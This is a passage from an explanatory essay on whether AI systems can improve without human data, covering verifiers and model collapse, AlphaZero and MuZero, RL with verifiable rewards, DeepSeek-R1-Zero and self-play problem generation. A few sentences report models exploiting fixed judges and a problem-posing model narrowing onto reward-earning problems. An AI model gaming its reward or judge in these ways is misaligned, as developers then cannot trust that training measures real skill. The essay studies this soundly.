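| Accepts 90% of right, 1% of wrong | 180 | 8 | 96% |

If every attempt has the same independent 20% chance of success, a model that makes ten attempts at each problem solves 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% of them. But a model could also average 20% by always solving 20% of the problems and never solving the rest. Ten attempts are then no better than one, and selecting the correct attempts gives the next model no solutions to the problems it most needs to learn.

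The verifier matters because its verdicts come from outside the model. Li and colleagues write *S* for such an outside signal and show that the inequality becomes

*I*(*X*; next model) ≤ *I*(*X*; current model) + *I*(*X*; *S* | current model).

The last term is whatever the signal adds to what the model already knows. In the example, the 10% verifier's verdict on one attempt gives about 0.36 bits of information about whether the attempt is right, compared with 0.72 bits from a perfect verifier. (A proof checker is an odd case, because an ideal observer could work out its verdict from the axioms. The model can't, so the verdict still teaches it something.)

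Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out how good the verifier has to be in a simple setting. For questions with two possible answers and unlimited generated data, the next model learns the right answers if the generator's error rate is below

1/(1 + *ψ*/*φ*),

where *φ* is the share of right answers the verifier accepts and *ψ* is the share of wrong ones. This is the same as requiring that more right answers than wrong ones get through. With *φ* at 0.9 and *ψ* at 0.1, the generator can be wrong up to 90% of the time. With *ψ* at 0.3, the limit is 75%, and a generator with an 80% error rate would make the next model worse.

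The researchers then tested selection on a harder task, calculating the eigenvalues (numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space) of 5 × 5 matrices. They trained a small model on 200,000 solved examples, and it got 20.2% right to within 1%. When it produced 50 candidate answers per matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time. But the candidate the model rated most likely was right only 19.2% of the time, so the model often produced a right answer but didn't rank it first.

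Next, they trained new models on the first model's answers. Without a check, a new model was worse than the first even after 10 million examples, 50 times the original training set. With a perfect check, accuracy nearly doubled. With 10 million examples, the new model still beat the first when the check let through about half of the wrong answers, whereas the two-answer formula would have allowed only a quarter. More errors were probably tolerable because wrong eigenvalues vary widely, so they reinforce one another less than wrong answers to yes-or-no questions do.

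In a second experiment, Feng and colleagues had a Llama 2 model summarise news articles and tried three ways of choosing the best summaries. The first was to choose those closest to summaries by professional writers. Training on the top eighth beat training on the full set of human summaries, but this method needs the human summaries, so it wouldn't help a developer who had run out. The second was to have Llama 3, a better summariser, choose. Its choices were about as good as random ones, so being good at a task evidently doesn't make a model good at judging another model's work. The third was to have the Llama 2 model itself choose. This improved on the original model, apparently because the summaries came from a large pool of articles it hadn't trained on, which brought in new information.

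### Thinking longer, then learning the answer

A developer can also use a technique called amplification, which applies more computation to each answer, for example by letting the model reason at length, use tools or compare several attempts. The developer can then use distillation to train a successor that gives the improved answer directly, with less computation.

If a model answers a kind of question correctly 40% of the time, and its wrong answers are spread over six alternatives, the most common answer in 100 attempts will almost always be right. A successor trained on those majority answers can give in one attempt the answer its predecessor needed 100 attempts to find. It can then use 100 attempts of its own on harder questions. The successor can use more of what its predecessor had learned, even though this training adds no outside information about the world.

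*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, July 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces much of this work to a method called STaR. The model writes out its reasoning, the developer keeps the attempts that end in the right answer, and the model trains on them before trying again. Newer methods use one model as both teacher and student. The teacher sees extra material, such as a reference solution, and the student learns to match the teacher's predictions without seeing that material.

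Some of these methods use no outside check. Chen and colleagues cite one that improved a model's programming by training it on its own answers, after adjusting the temperature and excluding unlikely tokens. Such gains are compatible with the inequality for the same reason as in the chess experiment. The survey leaves open where these gains stop.

Distillation can also teach the successor the wrong thing. If the developer checks only the final answer, the successor may learn faulty reasoning that reached the right answer by luck. A teacher that has seen the solution tends to write shorter, more direct text. According to the survey, students sometimes learn this style instead of the skill, which can destabilise training. A model can also carry out some procedures step by step that it can't learn from written examples. Because a model performs a limited amount of computation per token, it can't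 compress every long calculation into an immediate answer.

### When the judge shares the model's errors

The calculation in the table assumed that the verifier's mistakes were unrelated to the model's. Suppose instead that half of the 800 wrong solutions come from a misconception that the verifier shares, and that it accepts 90% of those but still only 10% of the other wrong solutions. The developer now keeps 180 right solutions, 360 that contain the misconception and 40 with other errors.

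The loop appears to be working because the share of right solutions rises from 20% of the model's output to 31% of the training data, but the misconception's share also rises, from 40% to 62%. If each successor reproduces its training data exactly, further rounds will eliminate the other errors and leave one third right solutions and two thirds misconceptions. More attempts won't help, because the verifier can't distinguish the misconception from a right solution.

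Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. They cite a study of models that rewarded themselves according to their own confidence, which found that the rewards favoured the mistakes the models were most sure of. In another experiment they describe, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55%, but a single outside check in the third round got the revisions moving again. (This measured how much the answers changed, not whether they improved.)

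A judge can also drift if it learns from its own verdicts. Li and colleagues trained one to infer what a conversation required of a response and then decide whether the response complied. Each version learned from the previous version's verdicts. The responses stayed the same, but the judge accepted fewer of them in every round until it rejected nearly all of them. In Song and colleagues' code experiments, the judge drifted towards approval instead.

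But Song and colleagues also proved that an AI judge is nearly as good as an outside reviewer if their chances of accepting each program stay close. If those chances never differ by more than 2 percentage points, and the reviewer accepts at least a quarter of what the model writes, the judge's selection would differ from the reviewer's in at most 8% of the training data. It is difficult to keep the judge and reviewer that close as the model changes.

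Keeping the judge fixed prevents drift, but the model can then learn to exploit the judge's gaps. Chen and colleagues rank proof checkers as the best checks, followed by software tests, trained judges, and finally a model's confidence in itself. They observe that the strongest demonstrations of self-improvement use checks near the top of this ranking, but describe this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. Even a sound check doesn't guarantee stable training. They cite a study in which a code model's success rate rose and then collapsed, sometimes almost to zero, although the check really did test whether the code worked.

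### When the tasks stop teaching

A loop also needs tasks of the right difficulty. With a perfect verifier, the verdict on an attempt with an even chance of success carries one bit of information. At a 99% success rate it carries only 0.08 bits, and if success or failure is certain, it carries none. As a model masters a fixed set of problems, they provide less training signal, and the developer has to find harder ones.

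Models can invent their own problems, but these tend to become less varied. If a developer rewards a model for posing problems that are hard for another model, the first model may settle on a narrow type that reliably earns the reward. It could, for example, keep posing multiplication problems with ever longer numbers. The problems would stay hard and the verifier would mark every answer correctly, but the solver would learn only multiplication.

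Chen and colleagues report this kind of narrowing in systems where one model poses problems and another solves them. They also cite evidence that long conversations between language models drift towards the same few patterns, whatever the starting topic. One of the studies they discuss concludes that such systems collapse unless developers control both which problems enter the training set and how closely rewards track correctness. A better verifier helps with the rewards but not with the choice of problems.

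### What model collapse implies for self-improvement

Models deteriorated most in experiments that had no outside signal, or one that tested the wrong thing. These experiments are good evidence against training models on all the text they generate, but much weaker evidence against training on answers that have passed a proof checker or a thorough set of tests, because rejecting wrong answers changes what the next model learns.

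The outside signal doesn't have to stay a constant share of the training data, either. Chen and colleagues repeat an earlier claim by Zenil that self-training must degenerate if this share shrinks towards zero. Zenil and colleagues have since corrected it. In their simple model, which ignores sampling error, each round removes a fraction of the remaining error equal to the outside share. If the shares are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the error remaining after *t* rounds is

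1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × *t*/(*t* + 1) = 1/(*t* + 1),

which falls to 1% after 99 rounds, even though the outside share has also fallen to 1%. If the shares shrink faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, half of the original error never goes away. Nobody has established how much outside signal a real language model needs.

When a model is trained with a verifier, its improvement is limited by which differences in quality the verifier can detect, not by the level of human writing. A proof checker will accept a valid proof that no person could have found, so it can still be used to train a model that is already better at mathematics than any human. But a judge trained on human ratings may be unable to choose correctly between two research plans that are both better than anything its raters could assess.

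## What AlphaZero showed about learning without human data

The rules of a board game are a perfect verifier because they determine who won without human judgment. AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016, still began by imitating human experts. In 2017 DeepMind dropped that stage and trained a new program, AlphaGo Zero, entirely by self-play, meaning that it generated its own experience by playing against copies of itself. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, says that expert data "may impose a ceiling" on the systems that learn from it, which matches the ceiling version of the objection.

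### The training loop

AlphaGo Zero has a single neural network that, for any position, outputs a probability *p* for each possible move and a number *v* between −1 (a loss) and 1 (a win) that predicts the result for the player to move. The network's parameters start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which explores ways the game might continue. It makes 1,600 explorations in about 0.4 seconds. Each one starts from the current position and follows a line of moves until it reaches a position that the search has not yet evaluated. The network evaluates that position, and the program adds the result to a running average for every move along the line. At each step, the search follows the move with the highest value of

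*Q* + *k* × *P* × √*M*/(1 + *N*).

*Q* is the move's average result so far, *P* is the probability the network gave it, and *N* is the number of times the search has tried it. *M* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position, and the constant *k* sets how much the search explores. Suppose *k* is 1 and *M* is 100. A move with a probability of 0.6, 80 tries and an average result of 0.1 scores 0.17. A move with a probability of 0.1, five tries and an average result of 0.3 scores 0.47, so the search tries the second move next, even though the network gave it a lower probability.

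The share of tries that each move ends up with, *π*, is usually a better guide than *p*. The program chooses its move according to these shares, with some added randomness so that it also plays unusual moves. When the game ends, the rules supply the result *z*, which is 1 for the winner's positions and −1 for the loser's. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, *θ*, to reduce the loss

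*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ + *c*‖*θ*‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves *a*.

- (*z* − *v*)² is the error in predicting the winner.
- −Σ *π*ₐ log *p*ₐ is large when the network gives a low probability to moves that the search favoured. It has the same form as the pretraining loss of a language model, but the search supplies the right answer instead of a human writer.
- *c*‖*θ*‖² penalises large parameters to limit overfitting, much like weight decay.

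The better network makes the next search stronger, and the stronger search gives the network better moves to learn from. In this cycle, search amplifies the network's play and training distills the result back into the network. The amplification in Go is very large. The final AlphaGo Zero network had an Elo rating of 3,055 when it simply played its most probable move and 5,185 when it used search. For comparison, a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

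### Beating the programs that learned from people

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four TPUs, Google's AI chips, while its opponent used 48. DeepMind then trained a larger network for 40 days on 29 million games. That network won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

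Better engineering explains much of the 100–0 result. Silver and colleagues found that two changes to the network's design each added roughly 600 Elo points. AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison, because it used the new design and learning algorithm but started by learning from human games. It also kept some hand-designed features, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of human data.

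They also ran a more direct test, training a network of the same design to predict moves in games that people had played on an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, it predicted 54.3% of the moves. AlphaGo Zero's network managed 49.0% after three days, and the larger one 51.3% after 40 days. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained player within its first 24 hours of training. (The paper's text also credits the human-trained network with better predictions of who won the professional games, but its own table gives that network the larger error, 0.207 against 0.177.)

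A network can be worse at predicting experts' moves because it plays better than they do. The test doesn't show that human games are useless, since the network trained on them wasn't trained further through self-play and was stronger early on.

AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals use, but later chose some previously unknown sequences more often. It also learned in a different order from people. Beginners learn "ladders", a simple pattern of repeated captures, in their first lessons, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training.

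### One algorithm for three games

AlphaZero generalised the method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues removed the parts that relied on the symmetry of a Go board and kept almost every other setting the same for all three games. For each game, they used 5,000 TPUs to generate self-play games and 16 newer TPUs to train the network. AlphaZero's opponents in chess and shogi, Stockfish and Elmo, were world champion programs that relied on evaluation rules people had refined by hand.

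| Program | Training | Opponent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero | 3 days | AlphaGo (2016 version) | Won 100 of 100 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 40 days | AlphaGo Master | Won 89 of 100 |
| AlphaZero, Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero, 3-day version | Won 61% |
| AlphaZero, chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | Won 155, drew 839, lost 6 |
| AlphaZero, shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | Won 91.2% |

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training on 5,000 chips. That is 20,000 chip-hours, or more than two years on a single chip. During games, AlphaZero examined 60,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 60 million, and it still won the match when it had only a tenth as much time.

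In board games, these results refute the third premise of the data objection, because self-play replaced human data and worked better. They are compatible with the claim that pure imitation has a ceiling, since AlphaZero didn't imitate anyone.

### The conditions for self-play

AlphaZero needed exact rules that a computer could simulate. Assuming about 200 moves per game of Go, AlphaGo Zero ran some 1.6 trillion simulations in its first three days of training, using nothing but computing power. A developer can't test a drug or a business plan that way.

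The result also had to be unambiguous, which required a small adjustment even in Go. People stop playing once both sides agree on who controls which territory, and the usual scoring rules aren't well defined if the game ends before the players have settled the borders. DeepMind therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with different scoring rules that a program can apply to any final position.

AlphaZero trained by playing against a copy of itself, so its opponent was always evenly matched and the games got harder as it improved. A fixed set of problems, by contrast, teaches a model less as the model masters them.

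Games are also short. At 0.4 seconds a move, a 200-move game takes 80 seconds, so the result of a plan is clear almost immediately. The search adds a training signal at every move, so the network doesn't have to learn only from the final result.

Under these conditions, data efficiency hardly matters. A professional who played three games a day for 40 years would play about 44,000, and AlphaGo Zero needed over a hundred times as many to win its first match. Self-play made games easy to generate, but the program still learned slowly from them. According to Nature (2017), Silver said that applying the approach more generally to real-world tasks would require an ability to learn from less data and experience.

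### Games that break the conditions

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, relaxed several of the conditions. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) replaced the rules in the search with a model of the game that MuZero learned. The model predicts only the likely moves, the likely outcome and any points scored along the way, which is all that planning needs. Its internal representation doesn't have to resemble a board. MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it at Go.

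It also learned 57 Atari video games, which lack an evenly matched opponent, can last much longer than a board game and award points throughout. Its median score, measured from the score of random play, was about 20 times that of human testers. It trained on 20 billion frames per game, equal to more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that repeatedly reanalysed its old games reached about seven times the human score with 200 million frames per game, or about 39 days of play.

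MuZero had to learn the rules from play, but it still needed a program that could run each game on demand and report a score. Searching further ahead helped much less in Atari than in Go, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate for Atari. Schrittwieser and colleagues did not address games such as poker, in which players hide information from one another.

Developers of programs for more complex games went back to human data. AlphaStar, which DeepMind built for the strategy game StarCraft II, first learned to imitate recorded human games. During later self-play, DeepMind penalised it for straying too far from human play. A StarCraft player can't see most of the map and takes thousands of actions in a game, so a program that starts with random actions is very unlikely to find a sensible long-term plan.

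Human data has a different use in Diplomacy, a seven-player board game of alliances, because a program playing with people needs their cooperation to win. Strategies that work well among copies of one program may depend on conventions that human players don't share. Meta's Cicero learned to negotiate from messages people had sent during games, and it planned its moves with the help of a model of how people play.

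### A network that transfers and a method that transfers

AlphaZero succeeded at chess, shogi and Go with the same learning method, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random parameters. The chess network can't play Go, and nothing it learned shortened the training for shogi.

Believers in a fast takeoff rely on this distinction. Critics often point out that trained networks cope badly with unfamiliar tasks. Forethought accepts this but argues that learning methods generalise very well. Engineers designed the Transformer, the network architecture behind language models, for text, but it also works for images, sound and robot control. Evolution shaped human learning for hunting on the savanna, and people now use it for string theory. On this view, automated researchers could develop a highly data-efficient learning method using only digital tasks, then apply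 it to jobs in the physical world. They could check for transfer along the way, for example by developing a method on code and mathematics and testing it on video games and accounting software.

Sceptics reply that AlphaZero succeeded because of the conditions it trained under. Chess, shogi and Go all have exact rules, a clear result, an equal opponent and a quick end. Success in all three shows that the method doesn't depend on the details of one game, but not that it can work without a simulator. Silver and colleagues themselves describe their approach as most directly applicable to games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and nothing is hidden.

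The sceptics are right that AlphaZero is weak evidence for transfer to the physical world. MuZero and the Transformer are better evidence, because they carried over to a much wider range of tasks. But they needed new data in each field, either from a simulator or from recordings. Forethought's argument therefore depends on a method that, unlike AlphaZero, can learn a new job from roughly as much experience as a person needs.

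Automated researchers would also have to discover that method, though parts of the search are already automatic. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six 'cofounders'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that in 2025 Junhyuk Oh, then at DeepMind, was among the first researchers to use AI to discover new reinforcement learning algorithms. In a broader test, described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had not seen the human method, achieved only 15% and 2% of its gain, respectively. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

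### The "Era of Experience"

In their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue for moving beyond human data. They think that in fields such as mathematics, coding and science, AI systems are approaching the limit of what they can learn by imitating humans, because developers have used most of the best human data and because that data doesn't contain new discoveries. They expect future agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions.

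Such an agent would keep learning for months or years, whereas today's chatbots mostly handle short, separate conversations. Its rewards would come from the measured consequences of its actions instead of a person's opinion of its answers. A health assistant might learn from its user's heart rate and sleep, and a tutor from exam results. The agent could also reason in ways unlike human thought.

This proposal lacks most of the conditions that made AlphaZero work. There is no exact simulator of a person's health, and exam results arrive months after the lessons. Sutton doesn't think better simulators would solve the problem. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his co-founder at the new company Oak Lab, believe the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent must keep updating what it has learned. They call synthetic data "a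 big mistake". If they are right, agents will have to gather much of their experience in real time, which is less favorable to a rapid explosion than self-play. AI research is a partial exception, since many of its experiments run on computers.

Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to found Ineffable Intelligence in London. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the goal as a "superlearner" that discovers everything through its own experience, from basic motor skills to intellectual breakthroughs, with no pretraining. That is a stronger commitment to learning without human data than AlphaStar's developers made, though three of them, including Oh, have since joined the company. Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, Kahn reports. In June it chose Google Cloud to supply its computing power, according to Stanciuc (2026)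 in *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. It doesn't appear to have published any research results.

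## Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is well suited to mathematics and programming because a program can check many of the answers. These subjects come closest to the games AlphaZero played, in which the rules determined who had won. Most of what people write has no equivalent test.

### One round of training

Suppose a developer has a mathematics problem and its correct answer, but no worked solution. A round of training goes as follows:

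1. The model writes several complete attempts, with enough randomness that they differ.
2. A verifier compares each final answer with the correct one and gives a reward of 1 or 0.
3. The training procedure compares each reward with the average for the group.
4. It adjusts the parameters to make the tokens of above-average attempts more likely and those of below-average attempts less likely.

In a widely used version, Group Relative Policy Optimization, the size of the adjustment depends on a number called the advantage:

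*A* = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.43. Each correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 ≈ 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25/0.43 ≈ −0.58.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
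| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

A rare success therefore has a large effect on training, while a problem that the model always or never solves provides no training signal. The procedure also limits how far each update can change the probability of an attempt, and penalises the model for moving too far from a reference copy of itself.

Training applies the same advantage to every part of an attempt. If the model makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, training reinforces both the mistake and the correction. Over many attempts these effects should partly average out, because corrections lead to right answers more often than mistakes do.

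### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The first public case at the scale of a leading model was DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started from a model that had only been pretrained, with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any one token. Developers had usually fine-tuned a model on written solutions before reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek skipped that stage because it suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model tried.

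The model made 16 attempts at each problem. Each attempt could be up to 32,768 tokens long, and up to 65,536 later in training. Fixed rules gave one reward for a correct answer and another for putting the reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek didn't use a second model as a judge because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges in long training runs.

On the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, the model's average accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts gave 86.7%. Both figures are well above the average human competitor's score. During training, the model's attempts grew longer, and it increasingly checked its work and tried alternative approaches, although DeepSeek had given it no examples of this during reinforcement learning.

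The reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek fixed this in the finished model, R1, with thousands of edited examples and further training. R1 scored 79.8% on the same competition, so the extra stages improved its math only a little. They did make it much better at following instructions.

### What still comes from people

During reinforcement learning, R1-Zero learned to reason at length without imitating worked solutions, but its base model had already been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of web pages and books, including a great deal of mathematics and code. DeepSeek reports that some of the web pages contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of its reasoning habits from those answers.

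Most of the problems came from people too. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 reasoning problems, including questions from mathematics exams and contests, programming competitions and multiple-choice science tests. Programs generated some of the logic puzzles. A language model wrote the test cases for some of the programming problems, but DeepSeek used people's correct and incorrect submissions to check which tests worked.

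Going by the average lengths DeepSeek gives, the mathematics, science and logic problems total about 13 million tokens, roughly a millionth of the pretraining data. RLVR therefore does a lot to relieve a shortage of prose, but it requires problems that are hard enough to be useful and have answers a program can check. Fewer people can write such problems as the required difficulty rises.

### Models that set their own problems

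In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model without human-written problems. The model invents programming exercises and solves them. In each exercise, it must predict a program's output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that fits several examples of inputs and outputs. Python runs the programs to check that each exercise works and that the solution is correct.

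The model also earns a reward for inventing good exercises. If it solves an exercise on every attempt or on none, the reward is zero. Otherwise the reward is one minus the success rate, so an exercise it solves once in eight attempts earns 0.875. Training began with one program that returned its input unchanged.

Absolute Zero, which trains a model on exercises it makes itself, raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in code from 40.2 to 50.4 on an average of mathematics and programming tests. The model's mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, although it had practised only on code. Starting from the general version of Qwen, Absolute Zero reached about 46.8, while the best comparable model trained on human problems reached 48.6 after practising on 57,000 of them. Training on human problems also worked slightly better with a Llama model. At this scale, self-made exercises were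 a good substitute for human ones, but not clearly better.

Gains rose with model size, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 10.2 at 7 billion and 13.2 at 14 billion. On tests similar to the training exercises, the smallest model levelled off, while the other two were still improving after 200 training steps.

In *R-Zero*, Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to do without the outside verifier as well. They made two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver answers each question ten times, and its most common answer counts as correct. The Challenger's reward is highest when half of the Solver's answers match the most common one.

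The average mathematics score of a 4-billion-parameter model rose from 42.6 to 48.1 in the first round and to 49.1 by the third, then fell to 46.5 in the fourth. A 0.6-billion-parameter model peaked after one round. The scores probably fell because the Challenger favors questions on which the Solver gives inconsistent answers, and the Solver's most common answer is least reliable on those questions. VentureBeat reports that the accuracy of these self-generated answers, judged against a stronger model, fell from 79% in the first round to 63% in the third.

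Later work has found similar limits. *Dr. Zero* (2026) used the same kind of loop to train models that answer questions with a search tool. Models with 3 and 7 billion parameters peaked within about 50 training steps, and later rounds added little or nothing. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) added some human data to the R-Zero method. The Challenger is given a few human-written examples when it writes questions, and the Solver is trained on both human-written and machine-written questions of medium difficulty.

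AlphaZero kept improving through self-play for much longer, but a language model has no evenly matched opponent to raise the difficulty, so it has to generate harder problems that are still varied and checkable. But these published experiments are weak evidence about where a frontier model would level off, because they all used small models and the gains in *Absolute Zero* grew with model size.

### Does RLVR add ability?

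A model that has learned to give a correct answer more often may not have learned to solve anything new. To tell the two apart, researchers use pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a pass@1 of 1% but a pass@256 of 92%. Pass@1 measures how reliable a model is, while pass@k at a large *k* approximates the range of problems it can solve at all.

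In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *Absolute Zero*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts grew. With 128 attempts per problem, a 32-billion-parameter base model's solve rate on one mathematics test was about 9 percentage points higher than its trained version's.

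For example, suppose a base model solves one problem 30% of the time and another 2% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rose from 16% to 45%, but its average pass@256 fell from nearly 100% to 50%.

Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the base model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it rarely got right, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. The pattern was the same in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass every test. The base model also assigned high probabilities to the trained model's solutions, which suggests that it could have produced them. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k at every *k*. The researchers concluded that RLVR as then practised mostly made a model better at finding solutions it could already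 produce.

NVIDIA researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier training runs had been too short and too narrow. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. The trained model solved some tasks that the original model failed no matter how many times it tried.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model can gain new abilities even as its pass@256 falls. A model that solves a problem in one of eight training attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so further practice on that problem can't raise its pass@256. The practice still makes the model rely more on a few favoured solutions and less on rarer ones that it may need for other problems.

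Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 7,500 mathematics problems for 20 epochs. Between the fifth and the twentieth, the average share of problems it solved in a single attempt (pass@1) on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the share it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began solving some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that it could solve before. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a problem is out of reach, since a model with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts 77% of the time.

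Their other experiment avoids much of that difficulty. They trained only on problems that the model had just failed eight times out of eight, using a variant of the method that makes failed attempts less likely even when none succeeds. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on hard tests. A refined version raised it from 53.3% to 63.3% on the 2025 AIME, which is only three more of the competition's 30 problems. On two larger tests, the refined version matched the base model or beat it by 0.2 points.

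*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also finds that problems a model solves only occasionally are most at risk. At a 2% success rate, eight attempts contain no success 85% of the time, so the attempts usually give no evidence during training that the model can solve the problem. The paper proposes keeping the model close to its original behaviour on such problems.

The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a pretraining checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32. If the model had first been trained on written solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning only made it more reliable, raising pass@1 but not pass@32.

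Two papers from November 2026 examined the models' internal activity. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints and trained simple classifiers to detect reasoning mistakes from that activity. The classifiers did about equally well at every checkpoint. The model had evidently not formed a clearer internal representation of mistakes. But its pass@1 rose by only 3.3 points, so there was little improvement to explain. Its pass@256 also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%, which by the usual standard is a small sign of new ability.

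*On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) could reconcile the findings. It reports that RLVR leaves a model's internal representations largely unchanged, so the model mostly gets better at easy problems. Training on hard problems can extend the range of problems the model solves, but makes it forget how to solve some easy ones. A test may therefore show a gain or a loss, depending on how much of this forgetting it measures.

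On this evidence, ordinary RLVR on small models mainly improves reliability, though it can add some ability when developers choose the problems and the length of training well. The distinction between reliability and ability matters less for long tasks. If a proof takes 50 steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, it succeeds about once in 56 million attempts. If training raises the rate to 95% per step, it succeeds about once in 13. Training has then made the proof practical to obtain, even though the model could already do every step.

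### How little one reward conveys

A verdict of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. In pretraining, the model gets a signal from every token. At a loss of 2 nats per token, each token carries 2/ln 2 ≈ 2.9 bits on average, so 32,768 tokens of text carry about 95,000 bits. The difference is very large, even though most of those bits concern incidental wording and the verdict concerns exactly what the developer wants to improve.

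DeepSeek trained R1-Zero for 10,400 steps of 512 attempts each, or about 5.3 million attempts. Leaving aside the reward for format, each attempt was marked right or wrong, which provides at most one bit, so the total was at most 5.3 million bits, less than a megabyte. That seems too little to teach a model much mathematics, and it fits the view that RLVR mostly draws on what the model learned in pretraining.

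The argument isn't conclusive, though. AlphaGo Zero had no pretraining, and the results of its first 4.9 million games contained at most 4.9 million bits. But its search also supplied a training signal at every move.

Language models lack such a reliable search, but developers can score intermediate steps as well as final answers. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites early work in which this was more effective than scoring answers alone. That work needed people to label each step, which is expensive, and later methods try to estimate each step's value automatically.

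Sparse rewards are a bigger problem when each attempt takes a long time. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because checking the results was too slow, and R1 improved only modestly in that area. If an attempt takes a day of work and earns a single reward, a developer needs to run many copies of the model in parallel for it to learn much in a week.

### Proofs that no person had written

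DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of R1-Zero's training because their correctness was too hard to check. AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind announced in 2024, avoids this problem by working in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. AlphaProof searches for proof steps much as AlphaZero searches for moves, and its network trains on the proofs that pass Lean's check.

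People have written few problems in Lean, so DeepMind had a language model translate about a million problems written in ordinary language, in many different versions. A mistranslation does little harm, because AlphaProof can usually still try to prove or disprove the resulting statement. For the hardest problems, it also generates many variations and trains on those before returning to the original. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems, including the hardest. It needed up to three days for a problem, while the contestants had nine hours for all six.

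People already knew how to solve those problems. FunSearch, an earlier DeepMind system, went beyond known results by having a language model write programs, scoring them automatically, and keeping the best. Chen and colleagues credit it with improved bounds for the cap set problem, which concerns how large a set of points can be with no three in a line. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, also selected programs by an automatic score, and found faster matrix-multiplication code and better ways to schedule work in Google's data centres.

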